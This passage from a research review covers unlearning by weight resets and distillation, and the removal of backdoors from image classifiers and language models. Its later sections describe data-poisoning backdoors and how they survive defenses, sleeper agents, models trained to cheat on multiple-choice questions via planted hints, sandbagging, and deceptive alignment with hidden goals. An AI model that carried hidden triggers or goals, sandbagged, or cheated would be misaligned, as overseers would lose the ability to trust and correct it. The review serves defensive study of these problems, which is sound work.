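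Another option is to decide in advance where the network will store information that may later need to be removed. Maini and colleagues trained a network in which some units were always active and others were active only for particular pictures. Removing the picture-specific units lowered accuracy on mislabeled CIFAR-10 training pictures from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labeled training pictures fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, while accuracy on new pictures rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. They measured this without further training, so it is unknown whether further training would have brought back the wrong labels.

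## How much must be reset before a function stays gone?

How much must be reset depends on how the network learned the function. Lee and colleagues, who trained the English and Korean models described earlier, had to shrink every weight by well over half before a model relearned a removed skill as slowly as a model that had never been taught it. In a model trained from the start to keep a subject in marked units, deleting less than 2% of the weights worked about as well.

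### Two students, one teacher

The bilingual model had about 100 million weights and had trained on a billion tokens in each language. In a parallel experiment with 300-million-weight models, the goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The arithmetic control, which was never taught multiplication or division, got extra English text in place of those problems.

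In both experiments, two students, one with the old weights and one with random weights, learned to copy the never-taught teacher. Training minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence between teacher and student,

KL = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to token i as the next one, and qᵢ is the student's probability. If the teacher gives two tokens 70% and 30% and the student gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6) ≈ 0.08. It is zero only if the two agree exactly. For both students it fell close to zero, on text that included the removed skill.

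The researchers then trained the teacher and both students on the removed material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. Because a badly chosen learning rate can make any network look resistant to relearning, they tried ten rates and, at each point, used the result from the rate that had brought back the most. As with Korean, only the student with the old weights relearned arithmetic quickly.

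The students had the same design, teacher and training data, so the gap must come from their starting weights. A general head start can't explain it, since the English-only teacher already knew English well and still learned Korean slowly. In the language experiment, the copying stage used as much text as the bilingual model's original training, yet it did not remove whatever made Korean easy to relearn.

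Some of the advantage may not have been specific to Korean. The student with the old weights had trained twice, which may have made its weights larger. A third student that started from another English-only model would have tested this, because it would have trained twice without ever learning Korean.

### Copying a suppressed model

A developer who already had a never-taught model would use it, so Lee and colleagues replaced that teacher with a model whose skill they had only suppressed. Their best method, MaxEnt, trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted material while preserving its other outputs. They measured the model's loss on each language, which is the average of −ln of the probability given to the correct token. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the ln(256,000) ≈ 12.45 that would result from guessing evenly among the model's roughly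 256,000 tokens. The loss on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. In the arithmetic model, accuracy fell from 86.75% to 1.25% on multiplication and division, and from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction.

The suppressed models relearned the function quickly. Student models that started from random weights and were trained to copy the suppressed models relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been taught it. This approach needs labels for less than 0.01% of the original training data, while filtering the data beforehand requires labels for all of it.

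Even a complete reset does not help much if the student then copies a poor teacher. Another suppression method, RMU, scrambles a model's internal signals on unwanted material. In the arithmetic experiment, it left accuracy at 6.8% on the removed operations and 62% on the others. The student that copied this model relearned the removed operations more easily than the one that copied the MaxEnt model.

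### Resetting by degrees

A complete reset also means training a whole model again. To find out whether a partial one would do, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which has three steps:

1. Suppress the skill in the trained model, for instance with MaxEnt. The result is the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage all its weights. The copy is the student.
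3. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs until it works properly again.

The rule for the damage is a form of shrink-and-perturb:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random weights.

With α = 0 the student is identical to the teacher, and with α = 1 and β = 1 it is a new random network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value, and a random draw multiplied by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 is added to it. A weight of 0.05 with a random draw of −0.03 becomes 0.02 − 0.0018 = 0.0182. If old and random weights are similar in size, what remains of the old weight is nearly seven times as large as the noise, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights.

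In the idealized ReLU network described earlier, shrinking the weights changed no predictions. It affects language models more because it changes how they distribute attention. An attention layer scores each earlier word by multiplying two signals, each computed with its own set of weights. Normalization keeps the input to these weights at its usual size, so shrinking both sets to 0.4 of their original values reduces the scores to 0.4² = 0.16 of what they were. Two words with scores of 4 and 0 would normally receive 98% and 2% of the layer's attention. After shrinking, the scores are 0.64 and 0, and the shares are about 65% and 35%.

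Verwimp and colleagues also multiplied weights by 0.4, as did Mallik and colleagues, but both groups did it to preserve what a network had learned. The damage in UNDO's second step therefore doesn't fully explain why a skill disappears. The third step also matters, because the student trains on Korean as well as English text, and for Korean the teacher's answer is close to an even guess. This training works against the old skill, whereas the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues repaired were trained only on the retain set.

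### The dose-response curve

Lee and colleagues tested eleven values of α between 0.1 and 0.8, with β fixed at 0.1 and five random seeds. Distillation stopped when the student had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the skill to keep, or after one pass through the original training data. They then ran the relearning test and placed each student on a scale between the suppressed model and the never-taught control:

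robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) ÷ (P_control − P_suppressed),

where P is performance on the removed skill after relearning. Suppose the suppressed model relearns to 80% accuracy, the control reaches 20% and the UNDO student reaches 35%. Its robustness is (35 − 80) ÷ (20 − 80) = 0.75.

For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with the computation spent on repair, and even α = 0.2 noticeably increased it. For multiplication and division, robustness became meaningful only from about α = 0.55. In both experiments, the strongest setting matched the control that was never taught the function, using 60 to 80% of the computation needed to train that control from scratch.

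These results don't establish that arithmetic is harder to erase than a language, because the arithmetic model was three times as large, was trained differently, and was evaluated with a different measure. Loss can change when the probability of every token shifts slightly, while accuracy depends only on whether the final answer is right, so gradual damage may not show up in accuracy until there is a lot of it.

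When the researchers varied the noise level β from 0.05 to 1 in the language experiment, it affected robustness and the compute required much less than α did. Noise helped mainly at α = 0.1, and full-strength noise was often no better than a fraction of it. In the airplane experiment, by contrast, noise had worked much better than halving the weights, probably because batch normalization could compensate for the halving. A language model's attention layers cannot compensate in this way. UNDO also starts from a suppressed model, unlike the halving method.

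With α = 0.6, UNDO resisted long relearning better than several methods that need less compute, including two designed for that purpose, sharpness-aware minimization and RepNoise. Sharpness-aware minimization steers training toward weights that can change slightly with little effect on the outputs. RepNoise scrambles the internal signals that carry the unwanted skill. Both lost much of their resistance by 500 steps. But UNDO needed a distillation stage that used about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic.

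### A model too large to repair

The price became a problem with Gemma-2-2B, a ready-made model with two billion weights. Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from it and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They could afford to distill on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in the original training. The table shows MMLU accuracy after distillation, with shrinking and no noise:

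| α | Share of each weight kept | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 100% | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.25 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 0.25. The setting that had worked in the small models left no measurable general knowledge in this one.

The researchers therefore used α = 0.25 for the main comparison. The reset models resisted relearning better than models with the same knowledge only suppressed, but their general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. Taking both into account, UNDO had no clear advantage over the other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair stage, and their figures support that explanation. If Gemma-2-2B needed 20 to 35% of its original data, as the small models did at α = 0.6, repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what it received.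 A large developer could pay for that, but nobody has shown that the dose-response curve has the same shape for a model this large.

A small reset can make a removed function easier to recover. Some of the relearning tests began by shrinking the weights by 5%, and RepNoise models were much more vulnerable to those tests than to the others.

### Is damage necessary, and is it enough?

Bruce Lee, the study's first author, has argued that robust removal requires sufficient damage, but that such damage does not guarantee it. Because the same weights support many skills, suppression mostly disconnects a skill from the output and leaves the supporting structure intact. Removing that structure means rebuilding much of the network, and the compute required depends on how much has to change. On this view, there may be no robust method for ordinary networks that uses little compute.

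The second half of the claim is easier to support. Gemma-2-2B at α = 0.6 was so badly damaged that it could only guess, so it had not selectively forgotten anything. The student of the poor arithmetic teacher still fell short after a complete reset.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They removed facts from Llama models by several methods, then retrained the models on the retain set, the forget set or both. The table shows results for the three-billion-weight model. The extraction score measures how much of the removed text the model can still reproduce. The score after retraining is averaged over the three kinds of retraining data.

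| Model | Distance the weights moved | General usefulness after removal | Extraction score after removal | Extraction score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taught control | – | 0.658 | 0.064 | 0.080 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.664 | 0.054 | 0.339 |
| Negative preference optimization | 1.5 | 0.663 | 0.082 | 0.188 |
| Selective pruning | 191.9 | 0.589 | 0.187 | 0.391 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 162.3 | 0.555 | 0.093 | 0.151 |

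Negative preference optimization trains a model to avoid the unwanted answers. It moved the weights less than a hundredth as far as selective pruning, which deletes units that are more active on the forget set. Yet its extraction score rose only about half as much during retraining (0.106 compared with 0.204). How far the weights move therefore does not reliably predict whether a function will stay gone. No model with lightly changed weights stayed near the control, however. Forget-retain pruning came closest, but it changed the model a great deal and lost some general usefulness, so the table does not refute the claim that damage is necessary.

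Forget-retain pruning is the researchers' own method. It sets selected weights to zero, choosing those that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. For a weight W, they calculate

importance for forgetting = |W| × (input on the forget set ÷ input on the retain set),

where "input" is the typical size of the signal that reaches the weight. There is a simple reason to expect a reset of such weights to last. The gradient for a weight is the error at its output multiplied by the signal at its input. If the signal is zero on all retained text, the gradient is zero too, and training on that text can't restore the weight. If the signal is a tenth of its size on the forget set, the weight recovers a tenth as fast for the same error. The protection weakens once someone retrains on the removed material, because the signal returns.

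Chen and colleagues turned this into a score for any removal method. The score is how closely the pattern of weight changes matches the weights important for forgetting, minus how closely it matches those important for retention. Across 30 models retrained on both sets, the score had a correlation of −0.78 with regrowth, compared with −0.36 for distance. When they excluded the models made by their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The score separates targeted from diffuse changes well, but is much worse at ranking methods that change nearly every weight slightly.

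Whether a function stays gone may also depend on the direction of the changes that remove it. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), later training can most easily undo changes along the directions in which a model's internal signals vary most. The paper proposes ignoring those directions during removal, so that the changes fall on directions with less variation.

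UNDO damages the whole network because it cannot locate the skill. Better targeting could reduce the damage needed, but in an ordinary network, targeting relies on estimates of where the skill is, and the selected weights also serve other functions.

### Choosing the place before training

Maini and colleagues avoided this problem in image classifiers by reserving units for particular pictures. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do something similar for skills. During training, a mask controls which parts of the network each example can change. In its simplest form, the update is

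new weight = old weight − η × m × gradient,

where η is the learning rate and m is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. After training, deleting the part reserved for the unwanted skill should remove it.

The researchers tested this on a language model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added extra units to some layers and routed selected words from these stories to those units. They then deleted the units, briefly trained the model on other stories to repair it, and retrained it on 64 stories from the forget set.

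When every forget story was labeled, gradient routing resisted relearning no better than RMU, after accounting for general harm to the model, and a model trained on filtered data resisted best. But when some forget stories were unlabeled, gradient routing beat even filtering. Filtering leaves unlabeled stories in the training data, and the model learns from them as usual. Cloud and colleagues suggest that gradient routing benefits from what they call absorption, in which features that the reserved units learn from labeled stories also help predict similar unlabeled ones. The unlabeled stories then leave less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

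They also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights by routing just 20 words and word pieces. After deletion, repair and retraining on virology text, the model's loss on such text was 0.182 higher than the original model's, while its loss on general text was only 0.032 higher. This comparison overstates how robust the removal was, because the model had far less text for relearning virology (two documents repeated for 20 steps) than for repair (32 steps of varied general text).

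### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, close a gap in the original method, which still let unwanted material change some of the weights outside the reserved part. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves some units and attention heads in every block and follows three rules:

| Training text | Parts the model uses | Weights that change |
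|---|---|---|
| Labeled for removal | All | Reserved only |
| Labeled for keeping | Unreserved only | Unreserved only |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The second rule teaches the model to manage without the reserved part, so that deleting it does little harm.

They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each of the 16 blocks, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. That comes to about 262,000 weights per block, or 4.2 million in all, less than 2% of the model.

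After setting these weights to zero, they retrained the model on equal amounts of biology and other text, and counted the steps until it knew biology as well as an ordinary model. The model with masking needed 350 steps. A model trained without biology articles needed 325, and a strictly filtered model, trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles, also needed 350. An ordinary model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed with RMU needed 50. With the strictly filtered model as the control, savings are (350 − 50) ÷ 350 ≈ 0.86 for the RMU model and zero for the model with masking.

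The masked model was slightly worse at general text than the filtered ones, which could have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models from earlier in training that had the same general performance. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained without biology articles. But its loss on biology fell faster at first, before the two curves met, so some of the knowledge had probably survived in a form that was easy to recover.

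This is the clearest exception to the idea that robust removal requires damage throughout a network. It works because training on labeled biology articles never changed the other 98% of the weights, so most of the separation happened during training and the reset only finished it. The method can't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

Masking also lowers performance. An ordinary model could match the masked model on general text with about 5% less computation than its full training. Even before the deletion, the masked model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. A looser form of masking reduced that figure to 30% but made the removal less thorough.

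Missing labels did less harm than they would with a filter. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabeled material had leaked into the other weights. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

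### Larger models and overlapping skills

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to five billion weights and several removable subjects. Each subject has its own small module in every feed-forward layer. Text on that subject always trains its module but trains the shared weights only part of the time. At every size, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, including after a short relearning test. When only half the training data was labeled, deletion reduced the 800-million-weight model's performance on the removed subjects to what an ordinary model reaches after 60% of its training, while filtering reduced it to what an ordinary model reaches after 85%.

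Roland and colleagues' relearning test used about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 92 million tokens of biology in the test by Shilov and colleagues. Roland and colleagues say that the smaller amount represents someone with limited resources, and that more data should bring back part of the knowledge even in a filtered model. They also do not know how well the separation would last through later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied routing at that later stage, confining unintended behavior to a removable add-on in models with up to eight billion weights.

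Overlapping skills remain a problem with routing. In the Wikipedia experiment, deleting the biology weights also weakened the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment, by as much as training with 38% less computation would have. Leaving biology articles out of the training data weakened knowledge of those subjects only as much as a 7% cut in computation would have, but that model also learned more biology from the articles that remained.

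## Do resets remove hidden triggers?

A backdoor is a behavior that a network has learned to show only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, an image classifier might recognize ordinary pictures correctly but label any picture an airplane if a certain small pattern appears in the corner. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding mislabeled pictures that contain the pattern. Tests on ordinary pictures miss the backdoor because those pictures don't contain the trigger.

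Backdoors are a good test for partial resets because clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so the network's response to it doesn't affect the training error. If the backdoor still works after a reset and retraining on clean data, the weights that weren't reset must have preserved it, since retraining couldn't have taught it. Clean retraining can still break a backdoor by accident when it changes weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary recognition.

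### Resetting the head

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, planted backdoors in image classifiers and tried to remove them by training on a small set of clean pictures (2% of the original training data for CIFAR-10). They then measured how often a picture with the trigger still got the attacker's label. When the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the training pictures, retraining only the head, here a single output layer, brought this rate below 5%. When the attacker had poisoned 1% or less, it achieved nothing. The table shows averages for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, over four kinds of trigger and two poisoning rates, 1% and 0.5%:

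| Defense | Trigger still works | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Train only the head | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Re-randomize the head, then fine-tune the whole network | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Re-randomize the head, freeze it, and fine-tune the rest | 15.1% | 91.8% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.4% | 93.3% |

Min and colleagues attribute the effect of the poisoning rate to the signals that reach the head. When many pictures are poisoned, the earlier layers turn triggered pictures into a distinct group of signals, and retraining the head easily breaks the link between that group and the attacker's label. When few are poisoned, triggered pictures produce much the same signals as real pictures of the attacker's chosen class, so retraining the head cannot separate the two. EU-k had the same weakness in the airplane experiments,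 where the memory was in the frozen layers.

On this account, resetting the head helps only if it forces the earlier layers to change. A new head that trains along with the rest of the network can learn to use the old signals. If the new head stays frozen at random values, the earlier layers have to produce new signals to suit it, which removes far more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy by about three points. Zhou, Vani and colleagues had used frozen random layers in a similar way to improve generalization.

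Feature Shift Tuning is a compromise between the two. It re-randomizes the head, trains the whole network and minimizes

error on clean pictures + α × (w · w_old),

where w_old and w are the weights of the old and new heads, and α sets the strength of the second term. The method also keeps w at the same length as w_old. Suppose the old head had just two weights, (3, 4). The product w · w_old is 25 if the new head is identical, 0 if it is (4, −3), at right angles to the old one, and −25 if it is the exact opposite. Training therefore favors a head that differs from the old one, and the earlier layers have to adapt. A random head already starts out nearly at right angles to the old one, but without this penalty, training can presumably pull it back.

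### Can one layer be enough?

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) claims that training the head alone can remove a backdoor, without a reset, given the right training algorithm. The researchers found that backdoored networks settle at weights where small changes sharply increase the error on clean data, and that successful removal moves them to weights where the error rises less steeply. Ordinary gradient descent on the head left four kinds of trigger working 94 to 98% of the time. Natural gradient descent, which accounts for how strongly each change in the weights alters the network's outputs, lowered this to between 0.4% and 2.6%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 5.4 points.

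The learning rate may partly explain the contrast between the two algorithms. Karim and colleagues used 0.01. Min and colleagues used 0.3 to 0.7 when they trained only the head, and ordinary gradient descent then worked at high poisoning rates. They also retested the natural-gradient method, mostly at poisoning rates of 5% or less. The table shows how often the trigger still worked, averaged over all their attacks on each dataset. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign pictures.

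| Defense | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 82.1% | 95.4% |
| Head only, natural gradient | 15.0% | 21.5% | 45.4% |
| New head, whole network fine-tuned | 43.9% | 67.0% | 1.9% |
| New head frozen, rest fine-tuned | 11.8% | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Resetting one layer therefore removed some triggers, but not reliably. The same head reset left two-thirds of the triggers working on traffic signs and almost none on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet network was a pretrained vision transformer, so perhaps more of its backdoor was in the head, but Min and colleagues did not test this. Freezing the new head on Tiny ImageNet lowered clean accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 5.6 for Feature Shift Tuning.

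In a later paper, *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) still try to move the network to a flatter region of the loss surface, but no longer rely on a single layer. The faster version of their method adjusts a small set of numbers derived from the network's weight matrices.

The accuracy figures also need a control. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight common defenses, none of them a head reset, to a backdoored network and to a nearly clean twin trained on at most ten poisoned pictures. Seven of them lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined it. Removing a backdoor therefore doesn't account for all of the accuracy lost after a defense.

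A defense can also seem to improve a network that was badly trained. For WaNet, one of the attacks in a widely used benchmark, the learning rate never drops under the default settings, so the network is less accurate than it should be before any defense is applied. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods then raised even the twin's accuracy, by 1.84 points on average. Min and colleagues used the same benchmark software, and in their WaNet tests a new head followed by fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%, a gain that probably has nothing to do with the backdoor.

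### Backdoors that return

A trigger that no longer works may still be easy to restore. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took networks that several defenses had apparently cleaned and trained them slightly further. In most of their tests, the trigger soon worked on the majority of pictures again, including in networks treated with Feature Shift Tuning, a defense that had looked almost perfect. A network that had never had the backdoor hardly responded to the trigger after the same further training.

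The control makes reteaching an unlikely explanation, so the surviving weights must have made the backdoor easy to relearn. This is evidence of savings but not of spontaneous recovery, because the experiment does not show that ordinary clean data would revive the trigger.

The never-backdoored network is an imperfect comparison because it had not gone through a defense. But networks fine-tuned on triggered pictures with the correct labels also resisted the further training, which suggests that fine-tuning by itself does not make a network easy to corrupt. Defenders usually can't use this treatment because they don't know the trigger. It also works differently from the resets, because its data directly contradict the backdoor.

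A barrier of the kind measured by linear mode connectivity separated every cleaned network from its backdoored original, so a barrier alone did not protect them. The resistant networks lay further from the original function along the straight line between the two networks' weights. Min and colleagues therefore designed a defense that reconstructs a likely trigger and calculates each update at a point partway back toward the backdoored network. With this defense, the trigger worked less than 5% of the time on average on CIFAR-10, even after the further training.

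### Language models

Language models can also learn to misbehave in response to a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, whose triggered behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make the model misbehave). It also cites evidence that a trigger for switching languages works largely through attention heads that the model already uses for the output language. Resetting those heads would also damage ordinary language use.

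He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers. A 20-billion-weight model did so on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Fine-tuning on honest answers lowered this to 5.9%, well below the model's 26.1% rate before the cheating training. But later training often brought the behavior back easily. Their method, which trains a model to recover from answers that have started to go wrong, lowered the rate to 2.0%, and its effect usually lasted longer. In a smaller model, though, plain fine-tuning held up better against extensive retraining on the cheating data.

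None of these methods resets weights. A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 of whether resetting layers removes backdoors or trained-in hidden goals from language models. An earlier paper, *BadPre* (2021), describes backdoors in pretrained language models that survive when a user adds a new head and fine-tunes the model for a task. Similarly, backdoors in the early layers of image models can survive a head reset.

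A few recent studies come close to a partial reset:

- *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on a small amount of data and merges it with the backdoored one. This dilutes the old weights, as shrink-and-perturb does, but with trained weights instead of random noise.
- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that noise in layers the backdoor training had left frozen did not stop the trigger in any of eight language models. Those layers had learned nothing about the trigger, so damaging them could not erase it.
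- *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) added noise to the weights of models trained to hide their abilities. The noise sometimes improved performance, but it also did so in models that were not hiding anything. The aim was to detect hidden ability, and the researchers judged the method unreliable even for that.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a more targeted method, which finds a single direction in a model's internal signals that carries the backdoor and edits the weights layer by layer to remove it. This direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so deleting all of it makes the model less safe. The method therefore has to protect the overlapping part. It also needs some information about the trigger.

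### A fresh student for a deceptive teacher

A complete reset followed by distillation does not require finding the backdoor. Bruce Lee's distillation experiments showed that a student with random weights relearns a suppressed skill slowly. Lee has suggested that the same approach might help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves safely while keeping hidden goals or tendencies that would lead to unsafe behavior. Lee's idea is that a fresh student would learn the safe behavior the teacher shows, but not its hidden goals or tendencies.

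Lee calls the following reasoning speculative. Neural networks fill in the gaps between the examples they train on. A student that starts with random weights learns everything from the teacher's outputs. If those outputs show only safe behavior, the student learns to behave safely across the range they cover. The teacher's hidden tendencies may lie outside that range, and the student would have to extrapolate to reproduce them because it did not inherit the weights behind them.

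The argument's first assumption is that the teacher behaves safely on every input used for distillation. If the distillation text contains the trigger, the teacher will show the hidden behavior and the student will copy it. If the text never contains the trigger, nobody can tell from it whether the student would respond to the trigger.

It also assumes that safe-looking outputs contain no usable trace of what the teacher hides. Lee supports this with research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data. Early experiments found this only when both had started from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found exceptions. They trained small language models to favor an animal, then trained students on number sequences that these teachers wrote. When teacher and student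 came from the same model, 97% of the students favored the animal more than any control did, and the typical difference from their matched controls was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of the students favored the animal more than any control did, and the typical difference was less than one point.

That still leaves Lee's proposal with some protection, but less than it seems. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, as in Lee's distillation experiments, starting from the same model as the teacher gave them no consistent advantage in picking up its preference. They learned much of the preference from the probabilities of animal names, even though the chosen animal's name never appeared in the training text. An output can therefore look harmless even when the probabilities behind it reveal the preference.

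One result favors a fresh student, meaning one that starts from random weights. Models with only 2,000 steps of pretraining acquired almost none of the preference from well-trained teachers, while models with 4,000 steps did acquire it. But a student that learns everything from one teacher would get past this early stage and could become receptive long before its training ended. Tang and colleagues did not test fresh students.

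Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on a fine-tuning method that trains only small add-on matrices, and that it disappears when all the weights are trained. Tang and colleagues, however, observed it even with all the weights trained.

An animal preference is much simpler than a hidden goal, but students can also pick up conditional behavior. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students from the same base model, trained only on number sequences from these teachers, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never on prompts with male names. A different trait, skill at counting letters, did not transfer to a student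 from another base model. It is not yet known whether a student that starts from random weights could pick up a backdoor.
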